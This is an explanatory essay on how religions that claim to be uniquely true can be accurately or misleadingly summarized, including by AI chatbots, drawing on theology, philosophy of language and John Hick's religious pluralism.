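# How AI Systems Present Religions That Claim to Be Uniquely True

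## What does it mean for a religion to claim that it alone is true?

Many religions teach that their central claims about God, the world and life after death are true for everyone, including people who have never heard them or who reject them. AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT often present such teachings as one perspective among many. Suppose a user asks what Christianity teaches about salvation, and the chatbot replies that Christianity is one of many paths to the divine. The user has received a theory about how all religions relate to one another instead of an account of what Christianity teaches. Many Christians would accept that theory, but the Catholic Church, the largest Christian body, rejects it. In *Dominus Iesus*, a declaration of 2000, the Vatican's doctrinal office wrote that it would be "contrary to the faith" to regard the Church as one way of salvation alongside other religions.

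Whether a reply like this misstates a religion depends on what the religion claims. Religions make quite different claims, and so do members of the same religion.

### Claims about truth and claims about salvation

A truth claim is a statement that a tradition presents as true of the world, regardless of who believes it. Much of religious life does not consist of such claims. The Muslim fast in Ramadan does not contradict the Jewish Passover meal, and a hymn may contain few claims. But the statement that Jesus died on a cross is a claim about an event in first-century Jerusalem. All four Gospels narrate it, and nearly all Muslim commentators take Qur'an 4:157 to deny it, so one side is mistaken. On other points, the two sides cannot both be right but could both be wrong. If there is no God, then Christians are wrong that God is a Trinity and Muslims are wrong that God is strictly one.

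Doctrinal exclusivism is the view that one religion's central teachings are true and that teachings contradicting them are false. This is a modest position, because anyone who asserts something thereby rejects its denial. Salvific exclusivism is the view that only one religion's way leads to salvation. People often confuse the two, but a person can hold one without the other. A Christian may think that Muslims are wrong about the crucifixion and still expect many of them to be saved.

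Inclusivism is the view that one religion is true in full, while others contain part of its truth or can lead people to salvation because of it. Inclusivists disagree about how much credit the other religions deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Diversity (Pluralism)* contrasts the Christian theologians Clark Pinnock and Karl Rahner. Pinnock held that outsiders can reach salvation but that only the one true religion offers a valid path to it, while Rahner did not limit the path to that religion. Like other inclusivists, Rahner still ranked one religion first, and he called people whom Christ saves within other religions "anonymous Christians".

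Religious pluralism is the philosophical view that several religions are about equally valid responses to the same ultimate reality. Its best-known defender was the British philosopher John Hick. The chatbot's phrase "one of many paths" is close to a statement of this view.

The word "pluralism" also has a second meaning, which often causes confusion. Social pluralism is the fact, or the policy, of different religions living side by side under equal treatment, and it implies nothing about which of them is true. In 1938 Jesse Cantwell, a Jehovah's Witness, stood in a Catholic neighborhood of New Haven, Connecticut, and played passers-by a record attacking the Catholic Church. The police arrested him, and in 1940 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction in a ruling that protects Catholic preachers as much as Witnesses. Cantwell believed that only his own religion was true, and his case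 strengthened social pluralism in the United States.

The division into exclusivism, inclusivism and pluralism comes from *Christians and Religious Pluralism* (1982) by Alan Race, an Anglican theologian. Race was classifying Christian attitudes toward other faiths, so his scheme centers on salvation, which suits Christianity better than it suits Judaism or Buddhism. Later writers have adjusted it. In 2002, Paul Knitter, an American Catholic theologian, proposed four models, splitting exclusivism into the view that other religions have no value and the view that God has revealed something through them, but not enough to save anyone.

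Philosophers use the terms even more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an exclusivist as anyone who believes that their own view on a disputed religious question is true, or at least closer to the truth than any competing view. The dispute may lie within a single religion. A Christian who thinks that God cannot control free human choices is an exclusivist on that question, since many Christians disagree. By this standard, almost everyone with a settled religious opinion is an exclusivist about something, not only fundamentalists. Exclusivists also need not think their opponents unreasonable. The philosopher Guy Axtell distinguishes "particularist" exclusivists, who hold that nobody can justifiably claim unique truth for a rival view, from "mutualist" exclusivists, who accept that their rivals can. Axtell doubts that the mutualist position is coherent, while Dirk-Martin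 Grube defends it as coherent and good for dialogue between religions.

Atheism is also doctrinally exclusive, although it has no doctrine of salvation. Someone who says that there is no God holds that the central claims of Judaism, Christianity and Islam are all false. They mean this as a fact about the universe that holds for believers too, and hardly anyone would describe it as true only for atheists.

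### How exclusive claims differ

The two New Testament verses that Christians quote most often on this subject concern salvation. In John 14:6 Jesus tells his disciples, "No one comes to the Father except through me." In Acts 4:12 Peter tells the Jewish council in Jerusalem that there is "no other name under heaven" by which people may find salvation. The verses leave open whether a person has to know that name to be saved. Salvific exclusivists believe that salvation requires conscious faith in Christ. Inclusivists accept both verses but take them to mean that Christ saves everyone who is saved, whether or not that person knows of him. They also cite 1 Timothy 2:4, where God wants everyone to be saved. Both groups would accept the summary "Christianity teaches that salvation comes only through Christ," but "Christianity teaches that only Christians go to heaven" takes a side in an old argument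 among Christians.

The Catholic Church has greatly changed its teaching on who can be saved without changing its claim to truth. The Council of Florence declared in 1442 that pagans, Jews, heretics and schismatics would go to everlasting fire unless they joined the Church before they died. In 1964 the Second Vatican Council taught, in section 16 of *Lumen Gentium*, that people can attain eternal salvation if they do not know the Gospel through no fault of their own, sincerely seek God, and follow their conscience with the help of grace. Under section 14, people who know that Christ made the Church necessary and still refuse to enter it cannot be saved.

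Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, then signed *Dominus Iesus* as head of the doctrinal office. It rejects the idea that religious diversity exists by right and in principle, as well as in fact. It allows that followers of other religions can receive God's grace, but describes their situation as "gravely deficient" compared with that of people in the Church. It also separates social from religious pluralism by stating that equality in interreligious dialogue applies to the participants' dignity, not their doctrines. A chatbot that relied only on section 16 of *Lumen Gentium* would make Catholicism sound close to pluralism, and one that relied only on the Council of Florence would omit what the Church taught in the twentieth century.

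Jehovah's Witnesses, who reject the Trinity and regard the other Christian churches as part of false religion, make a more sweeping claim. On their website, they address whether theirs is the only true religion by citing Jesus' words in Matthew 7 about the narrow road that leads to life and the broad one that leads to destruction. In 1989 their magazine, *The Watchtower*, taught that only Witnesses had a scriptural hope of surviving the coming end of the present world. Yet even they do not claim that only Witnesses will be saved. They say on their website that they expect God to resurrect many millions of people from past centuries and give them the opportunity for salvation.

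In Islam the argument depends on how one reads two verses together. Qur'an 3:85 warns that God will not accept any religion other than *islam*, and that those who seek another will be among the losers in the hereafter. Qur'an 2:62 promises God's reward to any of the believers, Jews, Christians and Sabians (a group that scholars have trouble identifying) who believe in God and the Last Day and do good. Ibn Kathir, a commentator in fourteenth-century Damascus, reconciled the verses by arguing that God accepted Jews who kept the law of Moses until Jesus came, and followers of Jesus until Muhammad came, but has since required people to follow Muhammad. Muhammad Asad, a twentieth-century translator, read *islam* in its ordinary sense of surrender to God and concluded that 2:62 states the conditions of salvation for everybody: belief in God, belief in judgment, and righteous conduct.

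The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, believed that Islam was true and that its message bound all humanity. He also argued that God's mercy would cover people whom the message had never reached, or had reached only in a distorted form. He thought their ignorance excused them without making their religion correct.

Jewish teaching comes nearest to fully separating the claim that a religion is true from the claim that people must join it to be saved. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, listed among the principles of Judaism that Moses was the greatest of the prophets and that God will never replace the Torah. If he was right, Christianity and Islam are wrong about matters central to both. Yet Jewish law does not require non-Jews to convert, and rabbis traditionally discourage applicants. A non-Jew who keeps the seven laws of Noah, a short code that includes bans on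 idolatry, murder and theft, has a share in the world to come. Maimonides added that the person must keep these laws because God commanded them through Moses, and not merely because reason supports them. Under his condition, even this exemption depends on accepting a Jewish claim about revelation. The statement "Judaism does not claim to be for everyone" is therefore accurate about the commandments that bind Jews but misleading about the existence of one God, which Jews hold to be true for everyone.

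Some Buddhist teachers have made exclusive claims, despite Buddhism's popular reputation for tolerance. In the *Mahaparinibbana Sutta*, the early account of the Buddha's last days, a wanderer named Subhadda asks him whether the leaders of rival schools have really attained the knowledge they claim. The Buddha sets the question aside and tells him that a teaching without the noble eightfold path has no true ascetics at any of the four stages of attainment, and that the other schools have none. Nichiren, a thirteenth-century Japanese monk, warned that the chanting practice of a rival Buddhist school led to hell. The present Dalai Lama has spent decades encouraging respect among religions without holding that they all lead to the same place. In interviews at Bodh Gaya, published in 1988, he explained that liberation as Buddhists describe it comes only through the practice of emptiness, the realization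 that nothing exists independently, and he excluded even some Buddhist schools from it.

Hinduism's tolerant image owes much to Swami Vivekananda, who told the World's Parliament of Religions in Chicago in 1893 that Hindus accept all religions as true. Readers often support this with *Bhagavad Gita* 4:11, where Krishna accepts people however they approach him. But in 9:23 Krishna says that people who devoutly worship other gods are actually worshipping him, in the wrong way, which is a form of inclusivism similar to Rahner's. Madhva, a thirteenth-century theologian from southern India, was harsher. He attacked the rival Hindu teaching that the soul and ultimate reality are one, and taught that some souls are by nature bound for eternal damnation.

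### Disagreement within a tradition

These examples come from different centuries and carry different authority, which makes it hard to summarize in three sentences what "Christianity" or "Islam" teaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some Christians believe only people who have consciously given their lives to Christ will spend eternity with God, others believe many who never heard of Jesus will too, and others do not believe in a conscious afterlife at all. Muslims differ over how free individuals are to interpret the Qur'an for themselves, and Hindus and Jews disagree among themselves just as widely. On a question such as divine power, conservative Christians are often closer to conservative Muslims or Jews than to liberal members of their own churches.

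The disagreement can involve a religion's highest leaders. In September 2024 Pope Francis told young people in Singapore that all religions are paths to God, and compared the religions to different languages. Some Catholics were delighted, and others asked how the remark fitted with *Dominus Iesus*, which remained in force.

A summary can therefore understate or overstate how exclusive a tradition is, though critics of bland AI answers tend to notice only the understatement. A chatbot understates it by reporting that Islam regards Judaism and Christianity as equally valid paths, which contradicts Ibn Kathir. It overstates it by saying "Islam teaches that all non-Muslims go to hell," which ignores al-Ghazali and Asad and presents the strictest interpretation as the position of the whole religion.

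In most of the cases above, however, the parties within a religion disagree about what happens to outsiders and how much truth outsiders have. They rarely disagree about whether the central teachings are true. The bishops at Florence and the bishops at the Second Vatican Council would have agreed that Jesus rose from the dead. A split between liberal and strict wings is a good reason to avoid saying that a religion condemns everyone outside it. It is a much weaker reason to describe the religion's teachings as one option among several, because most people on both wings don't see them that way.

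### Chatbots as a source on religion

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of writing. After each prediction, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct answer slightly more likely. Faith and Leadership's *Are you curious about Bible Chat, BibleGPT or Prayer Box GPT?*, a guide for church readers, compares the result to an assistant that has "read" a massive amount of information and, unlike a standard search engine, composes new answers from it. The training text includes creeds, sermons, polemics and encyclopedias, and a newly pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of any of them.

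Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves toward users. People write sample answers or rank the ones the model produces. Sometimes a second model does the ranking, using written principles. The developers then adjust the model toward the answers that rank well. The system prompt comes last. It is a set of instructions that a company or app builder places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and it changes the model's behavior without retraining. A parish could instruct a general-purpose model to answer as a Catholic catechist, while the same model would give another customer a survey of world religions. Such religious products are common. A 2025 seminar examined the design and faith-based assumptions of 45 of them.

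General-purpose chatbots have a far larger audience. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of requests to ChatGPT between September 2025 and September 2026. The company counted about 70 million religion-related requests a week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Of these, 45% concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Roughly 55 million requests a week therefore concerned Christianity or Islam, whose scriptures contain John 14:6 and Qur'an 3:85 respectively. Researchers have started to examine how chatbots answer such requests. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) featured an evaluation of 27 models by a group from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities.

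About 22 million of the weekly requests were for help studying religious texts. Another 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity dealt with Bible passages. These are mostly requests for explanation, and a user who wants a verse explained has not necessarily asked how it compares with the texts of other religions.

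OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth", and assigned that role to individuals, religious leaders and congregations. This policy rules out telling a user that Islam is false. Applied consistently, it also rules out telling a user that Islam and Christianity are equally true, because that is also a verdict on religious truth, and one that most Muslim and Christian authorities reject.

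The figures show what requests were about but not who sent them, and Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some users may have been learning about a faith other than their own. The five named religions also account for only 86% of the total. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* (Tejeda y Moreno, 2026), the pagan news site The Wild Hunt asked how OpenAI recognizes and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft, which the company's report does not explain.

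## How can an accurate summary still change what a religion claims?

A chatbot that lets its users decide whether a religion is true, as OpenAI's researchers recommend, can still tell them what each religion teaches. Even if every sentence in its reply is correct, the user may come away thinking that Muslims regard Islam as true only for Muslims.

### Asserting, attributing and relativizing

An imam who preaches that Muhammad is the final prophet is asserting it, and is mistaken if God has sent another prophet since. A journalist who writes "Muslims hold that Muhammad is the final prophet" is attributing the claim to Muslims, and a survey of Muslims could confirm or refute that sentence. It can be true whether or not Muhammad is the final prophet, so a Muslim, a Christian and an atheist can all write it honestly.

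Taken at face value, "It is true for Muslims that Muhammad is the final prophet" means that the claim is true for Muslims and not for other people. This misstates what Muslims hold, which is that Muhammad is the final prophet and that anyone who denies it is wrong.

The difference between attributing a belief and relativizing it matters most when two religions conflict. Muslims hold that Muhammad was the final prophet, while Bahá'ís hold that God sent a later messenger, Bahá'u'lláh, in the nineteenth century. A writer who attributes each belief to its community reports both accurately and leaves the contradiction in place, so at least one community is mistaken. Saying that each belief is true for the people who hold it removes the contradiction, because then nobody is mistaken.

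A writer can also relativize a religion's claim while reporting it, as in "Muslims believe that Islam is the right path for them." This is an ordinary attribution, but it is wrong about mainstream Islam. Such errors are easy to catch, but distortions are harder to spot when no sentence is false.

### What readers infer and what writers take for granted

The philosopher H. P. Grice used the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys by saying something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan concludes that she isn't going, although she hasn't said so. If she has to work but plans to go anyway, she has misled him without lying.

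Grice argued that people in conversation assume speakers are trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. His best-known example is a reference letter for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. Both compliments may be accurate, but the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy, because a teacher with anything better to report would have reported it. Similarly, a summary of Christianity that covers its music, charities and sense of community, but not whether Jesus rose from the dead, can lead readers to conclude that the resurrection matters little to the religion.

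Speakers can usually cancel an implicature. "Some athletes smoke" normally implies that not all of them do, but the speaker can add "in fact, all do" without contradiction. The same test works on summaries of religions. "Islam gives Muslims a sense of purpose, and they hold that its teachings are true for everyone" is consistent, so the first half doesn't literally limit Islam's truth to Muslims, though a reader could infer that limit from it.

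Presuppositions, the things a writer takes for granted, are harder to cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains that they typically survive when someone negates the sentence or turns it into a question. For example, someone who answers "Hinduism is the oldest of the many paths to God" with "No, it isn't the oldest" has still accepted that there are many paths, and so has someone who asks whether it is the oldest. A reader who thinks there is only one path has to challenge the phrase "the many paths to God." The writer cannot fix the sentence by adding "but there is only one path to God," because it would then contradict itself.

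Verbs can also imply whether a belief is true. Unlike "believe", "know" normally presupposes that what follows is true. "Recognize" works similarly, so "Muslims recognize Muhammad as the final prophet" favors Islam's view, while "Muslims claim" hints at doubt. "Hold" and "teach" are about the most neutral options in English.

Grice was describing what speakers mean, and people disagree about whether a chatbot means anything. We don't need to settle that here, because philosophers also apply the term "implicature" to sentences. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, even though a particular speaker may not intend it. Readers also interpret a chatbot's text with habits they learned from people.

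### How wording and layout relativize a claim

Even the word "for" can make a universal claim sound as if it applies only to believers. "For Jews, pork is off limits" accurately describes Jewish law, which binds only Jews. "For Jews, there is one God" has the same grammar, but Jews hold that there is one God for everybody. Most writers who use the phrase mean "according to Jews," and the context often makes that clear. "For believers, Jesus rose from the dead" could mean that believers think he did, or that the resurrection is real only within their faith.

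A summary can also replace a belief with its benefits. "Many Christians find hope in the story of the resurrection" would be true even if Jesus had stayed dead. It would not have satisfied Paul, who thought the hope was worth having because the resurrection had happened. In 1 Corinthians 15 he argues that if Christ did not rise, faith is futile, and that Christians whose hope in Christ is for this life only are the most pitiable of people.

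Some summaries omit the part of a teaching that denies other teachings. The Muslim declaration of faith begins by denying that there is any god but God. The summary "Muslims worship God and honor Muhammad as his messenger" includes what the declaration affirms but leaves out this denial. A polytheist could read it without noticing any disagreement with Islam.

Harmonizing has a similar effect, but it works by making claims more general. Christians and Muslims both revere Jesus, and the Qur'an calls him the Messiah and says he was born to a virgin. But it also denies that he is the son of God, which most Christians would call the most important fact about him. A still more general summary could say that both religions value compassion and justice, but most atheists value them too.

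A summary's layout can make a religion's claims look like one option among several, even when every sentence is accurate. A table might have equal columns for Christianity, Islam and Buddhism and a row labeled "Path to salvation." The label implies that all three are routes to the same goal, although a Buddhist seeking release from rebirth and a Christian hoping for eternal life with God are not obviously after the same thing. The format works for comparing phones, which don't contradict each other, but it has no place to show that the claims in one column deny those in another.

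A chatbot may also end its summary with a line like "Ultimately, which path you follow is a personal decision." If this means that nobody may force a religion on anyone, Muslims can cite Qur'an 2:256, "There is no compulsion in religion." But the verse goes on to state that right guidance is now clearly distinct from error, so it affirms both freedom to choose and a single correct choice. A reader could easily take the chatbot's line to mean that there is no correct choice. How often models write such lines needs to be tested.

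### The final prophet, written five ways

Qur'an 33:40 calls Muhammad the Seal of the Prophets. Sunni and Shia Muslims take this to mean that no new prophet will come after him, though they expect Jesus, who was already a prophet, to return. Bahá'ís believe that God sends messengers about every thousand years, that Muhammad was one, and that Bahá'u'lláh's teachings have superseded his. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims and follow Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, who founded their movement in nineteenth-century India. They read "seal" as a sign of Muhammad's perfection. They believe Muhammad brought the last religious law but that lesser prophets who depend on his law can still appear, and most believe Ghulam Ahmad was one.

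A writer could present the mainstream Muslim claim in any of these ways:

| Wording | Literal meaning | What a reader may infer | Conflict with Bahá'í and Ahmadi teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Muhammad is the final prophet, and no new prophet will come after him." | A claim about what God has done and will do | The writer accepts this Muslim teaching | Contradicts both |
| "Sunni and Shia Muslims hold that no new prophet can come after Muhammad." | A report of what these Muslims hold | Little, if the question was what Muslims teach; doubt or reluctance, if the question was whether Muhammad really was the last prophet | The writer contradicts neither, but the reported claim contradicts both |
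| "Muslims honor Muhammad as the Seal of the Prophets." | A report that Muslims give Muhammad a title | The title is a mark of respect and rules nothing out | None visible |
| "For Muslims, Muhammad is the final prophet." | Unclear: either a report of belief or a claim about truth for Muslims | Other people may have other final prophets, or none | As a report, the same as for "hold that"; as a claim about truth for Muslims, none |
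| "Islam, with Muhammad as its final prophet, is one of many paths to God." | A claim that many religions lead to God | Muhammad is final only within Islam, and people who follow a later prophet are not mistaken | The conflict over finality disappears |

The sentence about the title may leave out the most, although it looks the safest. Bahá'ís and Ahmadis can also call Muhammad the Seal of the Prophets, since each community has its own explanation of the phrase. The sentence does not mention the absolute finality of Muhammad's prophethood, so a reader could not learn from it why most Muslims refuse to accept Ahmadis as fellow Muslims. In 1974 Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution to classify people who do not believe in that finality as non-Muslims.

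If a writer shortens the attribution "Sunni and Shia Muslims hold" to "Muslims hold," the sentence implies that Ahmadis are not Muslims, which is part of the dispute.

The "many paths" sentence states a theory of religion outright. A writer might choose this wording to avoid taking sides, but none of the three communities holds that theory. Sunni and Shia authorities reject it, and Ahmadis believe Muhammad's law is the last and is meant for all humanity. Bahá'ís come closest, since they regard Islam as a true religion revealed by God, but they also believe a newer revelation has replaced its teachings.

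### "True for Muslims" as a theory of truth

Some philosophers defend relativism about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes its simplest form as the view that what is true for one person or group may not be true for another, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to settle the matter. On this view, a statement is true only relative to a culture or system of belief, just as an object is to the left only relative to something else. The claim that witchcraft causes misfortune could then be true within the framework of the Azande, a people of central Africa, and false within that of Western science.

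The philosopher Harvey Siegel doubts that "true for" describes a distinct kind of truth. He finds it easier to understand "true for members of my culture" as a statement of what they believe. A relativist needs the phrase to mean more than "they believe it" and less than "it is true," and Siegel argues that nobody has explained what that meaning would be. If he is right, "true for Muslims" is only a confusing way of writing "Muslims believe."

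An objection to relativism that goes back to Plato is that if all truth is relative, then so is the truth of relativism, and people who reject it are right by their own standards. Someone who is a relativist only about religion avoids this objection, because relativism is a philosophical claim, not a religious one. A careful thinker can hold this position, but it needs an argument.

John MacFarlane, a leading defender of a newer version of relativism, has set out what such an argument would need to show. MacFarlane (2005) points out that relativizing truth doesn't by itself make someone a relativist, since logicians do it routinely. "It is raining," for example, is uncontroversially true at some times and places and false at others. In his relativism, truth can also depend on who assesses a claim. Suppose that Ann calls pretzels tasty and Bob denies it. On one analysis, each is describing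 their own taste, so neither is wrong, but they don't disagree either. On MacFarlane's analysis, Ann accepts and Bob rejects the same claim, which is true relative to Ann's taste when she assesses it and false relative to Bob's when he does. They therefore disagree, though neither has made a mistake.

If a Sunni and a Bahá'í argue about whether Muhammad was the final prophet, the first analysis implies that they are talking past each other, since each is describing their own tradition. The second implies that they really disagree but that neither is wrong. Both conclusions would surprise the Sunni and the Bahá'í, who each think that the question is about what God did and that the other is mistaken.

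Philosophers have proposed this kind of relativism for taste, morality, statements about what might be the case, and statements about the future. In the version for the future, a statement's truth depends on when someone assesses it, not on the assessor's religion, so it does not make "no new prophet will come" true for one religion and false for another, even though that claim is partly a prediction. Whether Ghulam Ahmad was a prophet is also a question about the past, since he died in 1908. A writer who means "true for Muslims" literally is applying a disputed theory to a subject that its best-known defenders did not design it for, probably by accident.

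### When "one view among many" is plain sociology

Mentioning other religions does not always imply relativism. Even the strictest imam would agree that Islam is one of many religions. A user who asks which religions people practice in Singapore should get a list, and nobody would read that list as a claim about which religions are true. People whose neighbors belong to several faiths hear "one view among many" every day and may take it to mean only that their neighbors believe different things.

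Grice's critics object that his style of reasoning predicts implicatures that nobody draws. A speaker who says "some athletes smoke" could have said "several athletes smoke," which is more informative, so by Grice's logic the speaker must be denying that several do. Ordinary listeners don't hear it that way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unsolved problem for the theory. Someone who argues that a chatbot denied Islam's universal claim by failing to mention it is reasoning in the same way and could be just as wrong, since every summary leaves out most of its subject.

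Still, context can make the inference reasonable. "The view that vaccines prevent measles is one view among many" is accurate as sociology, since some people deny that they do. Readers would object because they expect a writer who knows of decisive evidence to mention it. Few readers expect a chatbot to have decisive evidence about Muhammad, so the same phrase suggests less when applied to Islam. It suggests more when the user asked only what Islam teaches. A reader who assumes that the reply is relevant will look for a reason why it mentions other religions, and may conclude that the teaching is optional.

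### What readers make of attributed claims

The closest experiments on whether readers draw such inferences used news headlines. In *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers' perceptions of objectivity*, Chuey, Luo and Markman (2023) ran six studies in which some people read headlines such as "Tortoise breeders believe tortoises are becoming more popular pets." Others saw "know" in place of "believe," or the claim with no attribution. The researchers asked how likely the claim was to be true, and whether it had a single correct answer or was a matter of opinion.

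"Believe" and "think" made claims look more like opinion in all six studies. Their effect on judgments of truth was much weaker. It appeared when participants judged both whether each headline was true and whether it was opinion. When separate groups answered one question each, it disappeared for everyday topics and specific climate findings but remained for headlines about climate change in general. So one of these verbs could leave a reader no more doubtful that tortoises are gaining popularity but more inclined to think the answer depends on whom you ask, which is very close to relativizing the claim.

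Chuey and colleagues found the same pattern in *Epistemic language in news headlines shapes readers' perceptions of objectivity* (2024), a larger set of eight studies with 2,785 participants. In every study, participants saw claims with "believe" as more subjective than claims with "know" or with no attribution, but the verb had little consistent effect on whether they thought the claims were true.

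Not all attribution had this effect. In the two 2023 climate studies, the researchers also tested "say," the most common verb in real headlines about climate change. Readers rated claims that people "say" as more objective than claims that they "believe." If the result carries over to religion, "Muslims say that Muhammad is the final prophet" would make the claim seem more objective than "Muslims believe" would, though the two wordings seem equivalent.

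The effect may not carry over to religious claims. The studies covered everyday topics and climate change, and none of them tested a religious doctrine. Many readers may already see religious claims as opinions, in which case the verb would make little difference. The headlines also appeared on their own, whereas a chatbot can explain that believers intend their claim to apply to everyone.

Research on side-by-side presentation is even less direct. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which news stories that included disagreement among experts made readers less certain about climate science, while stories that supplied context made them more certain. Presenting rival religions in equal columns might similarly make readers less certain about which is right. But the experiment measured only uncertainty, and a reader can be unsure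 which religion is right without thinking that each is right for its own followers.

Evidence also suggests that "believe" is the normal word for religion. In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences about what someone thinks or believes. In all five countries, participants chose "believe," or its local counterpart, more often for religious statements than for statements such as that Brazil is in South America. They were not using the word to distance themselves from other people's religions, since the devout Christian samples from Ghana and Vanuatu used it even more for statements from their own. A chatbot that writes "Christians believe" is therefore using the word many Christians would choose.

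Some anthropologists have worried about the word "belief." Van Leeuwen and colleagues quote Christina Toren's warning that researchers may misrepresent the people they study by describing what those people *know* as belief. Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude, however, that religious belief and matter-of-fact belief are different attitudes, and that people in many cultures recognize the difference. In their third study, they kept the content the same and changed only the setting. Kerry refuses aspirin for headaches because a medical school taught her that it is not a cure, and Terry refuses it because her church taught her the same thing. Participants were more likely to use "believes" for Terry than for Kerry, except in the sample from rural Ghana.

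The two women hold the same view about aspirin, so if aspirin does cure headaches, Terry is as wrong as Kerry. This finding therefore doesn't show that religious people make no claims about the world.

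## Is religious pluralism neutral between religions?

If John Hick's account of religious pluralism is right, Christianity, Islam and Buddhism are each mistaken about something important. Hick spent much of his career working out how these religions could all point to the same reality. A writer who wants to be fair to their followers may decide that it is safest to say they do, since this ranks no religion first.

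Hick was born in Yorkshire in 1922, converted to evangelical Christianity as a law student and became a Presbyterian minister. In 1967 he became a professor of theology at the University of Birmingham. Muslims, Sikhs and Hindus were settling in the city, and he worked with them on community relations. He saw in them the same values and conduct he admired in Christians, and began to doubt that a loving God would send people of other faiths like these to hell.

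### The Copernican revolution

In *God and the Universe of Faiths* (1973), Hick compared Christian theology with astronomy. Ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe found that the planets did not move as they expected, so they added epicycles, small circles riding on larger ones, to make the theory fit. Copernicus put the sun at the center instead. Hick thought Christians had placed their own religion at the center of the universe of faiths, and that Rahner's idea of "anonymous Christians" was an epicycle, added to account for good people outside the Church. He proposed to put God at the center and make Christianity one of the planets.

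The Catholic theologian Gavin D'Costa objected that Hick's revolution undermined itself. In *Paradox and Paradigms*, Loughlin summarizes the objection before defending Hick. The argument for moving Christianity out of the center depends on there being a God who loves everyone, but Hick learned of that God from Christianity, which teaches that God revealed himself definitively in Jesus. If Christianity is only one religion among several, it is unclear why Hick may rely on its picture of God. A Buddhist could add that putting God at the center isn't neutral, since Buddhists do not believe in a creator.

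In his writings of the 1980s and 1990s, Hick replaced the personal God of his earlier view with what he called "the Real", which might be the object of Buddhist as well as Christian devotion. D'Costa accused him of holding both views at once. In *The possibility of religious pluralism*, Hick (1997) answered that he had openly replaced the first view with the second.

### The Real in itself and the Real as people experience it

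Hick set out the mature theory in *An Interpretation of Religion* (1989). He started by assuming that religious experience, though partly imagination, is also a response to something real, and he acknowledged that this assumption was religious. A Christian who assumes this can point to the results in people's lives, such as the love, joy, peace and patience that Paul lists in Galatians 5. Hick saw similar results among Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, so he extended the same trust to their experience.

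Religious communities report very different experiences. Hick explained this by supposing that there is one Real, which people experience in different ways. He thought this was simpler than supposing that each community is in touch with a different god, so that in Birmingham, for example, the Holy Trinity answers prayers in Edgbaston while Allah answers them in Small Heath.

To explain how that could happen, Hick borrowed the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant's distinction between a thing as it is in itself and as it appears to us. Kant thought the mind organizes whatever it receives, for example by placing events in space and time, so we never perceive anything as it is in itself. Hick argued that something similar happens in religion, but he thought the organizing concepts vary between cultures, while Kant thought all human minds share the same ones.

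In Hick's theory, people who think of the Real as a person experience it as Yahweh, the heavenly Father, Allah, Vishnu or Shiva, which he called *personae* of the Real. Others experience it as Brahman, the Tao, nirvana or emptiness, which he called *impersonae*. Hick held that the Real in itself is neither personal nor impersonal. On this theory, it makes no sense to ask whether Islam is truer than Mahayana Buddhism, because the two are, in the words of *John Hick's Interpretation of Religion*, "cognitively parallel rather than rival" ways of experiencing the Real.

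Hick judged religions by their effect on people. He held that all the great traditions try to turn people from self-centredness to Reality-centredness, and that inner peace and compassion for others are the signs of success. He thought that, as far as anyone can tell, none of these traditions succeeds noticeably more often than the rest, an empirical claim that is very hard to test.

Hick said that some movements fail the test, including Nazism and Aum Shinrikyo, the group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. When D'Costa wrote that Hick regarded all religions as paths to the Real, Hick called it a slip and italicized the word "all". The popular saying that all religions lead to God therefore goes further than Hick, the best-known pluralist, because it includes every religion and calls the destination God rather than the Real.

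### Literal truth and mythological truth

Christians and Buddhists make incompatible statements about what is ultimate, so Hick could not accept them all as literally true, in the sense of matching the facts. He called a statement mythologically true if it is not literally true of its subject but tends to give people the right attitude toward that subject. "God loves us as a father loves his children" fits the heavenly Father whom Christians experience, but it is not literally true of the Real in itself. Hick would call it mythologically true because people who believe it tend to become less selfish.

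Hick's pluralism required him to tell Christians that the Trinity does not literally describe ultimate reality, for them or for anyone else. This is different from calling the doctrine "true for Christians."

John Hick, a pluralist, reinterpreted his own church's central doctrine. Most churches teach that Jesus was fully God and fully human. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick*, he came to interpret the incarnation, the atonement and the Trinity as metaphor or myth instead of metaphysics. For Hick, Jesus was a man so open to God that God could act through him, and "God incarnate" is a metaphor for that openness. Hick had historical reasons for this reading, but his pluralism also required it, because a religion founded by God in person would have an excellent claim to be better than the others.

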